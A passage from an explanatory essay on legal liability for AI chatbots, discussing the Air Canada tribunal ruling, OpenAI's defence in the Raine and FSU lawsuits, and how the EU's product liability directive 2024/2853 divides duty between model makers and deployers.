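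Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and that a page linked in the chatbot's reply gave the correct policy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

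The decision applies the deployer view after the event. A hospital whose assistant misstated its cancellation policy could hardly blame the model, and a correct page elsewhere on its website might not help. Still, the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also didn't examine how the chatbot worked or consider what the supplier should have disclosed. The decision gives deployers a reason to test their assistants but doesn't require them to publish what they tested.

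### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

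OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The terms prohibited people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and prohibited all users from using it for self-harm or getting round its safeguards. This is a defence in a pleading, not a finding by the court. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the service, so the case doesn't concern how a provider and a separate deployer should share the duty.

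OpenAI's defence places the duty on the user, which none of the four positions recommends. It comes closest to what sceptics fear, a written boundary that mainly protects whoever wrote it. OpenAI has a point that a company can't be responsible for every way people defeat its safeguards, but a service can at least try to check users' ages. The terms OpenAI cited covered what was forbidden, but not when the safeguards were likely to fail. They did not deal with the length of a conversation, although OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards became less reliable in long exchanges.

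OpenAI has made a related argument about foreseeability in Florida, where a woman is suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in mid-October.

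### The EU's new product liability directive

A defence based on terms of use would be weaker under the EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853), which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

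Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider both its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The preamble gives the foreseeable behaviour of children as an example. It also says that a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by attaching warnings alone. The directive forbids contract terms that exclude liability to the injured person, but courts may reduce compensation if that person was partly at fault.

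Suppose a patient has a stroke after the hospital's assistant wrongly advises stopping a blood thinner. The directive counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so the patient might have a claim against the hospital. The model company might also be liable as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. The model company can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the hospital's assistant, for example because the hospital omitted a filter specified in the documentation. Courts will have to decide how these rules apply to a model that a hospital accesses through someone else's servers.

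The directive therefore supports a divided duty and gives both parties a financial reason to record their assumptions. It doesn't require either to publish test results in advance. But once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the defendant refuses. Such an order might give the patient's lawyers the test results that the hospital needed before it launched the assistant.
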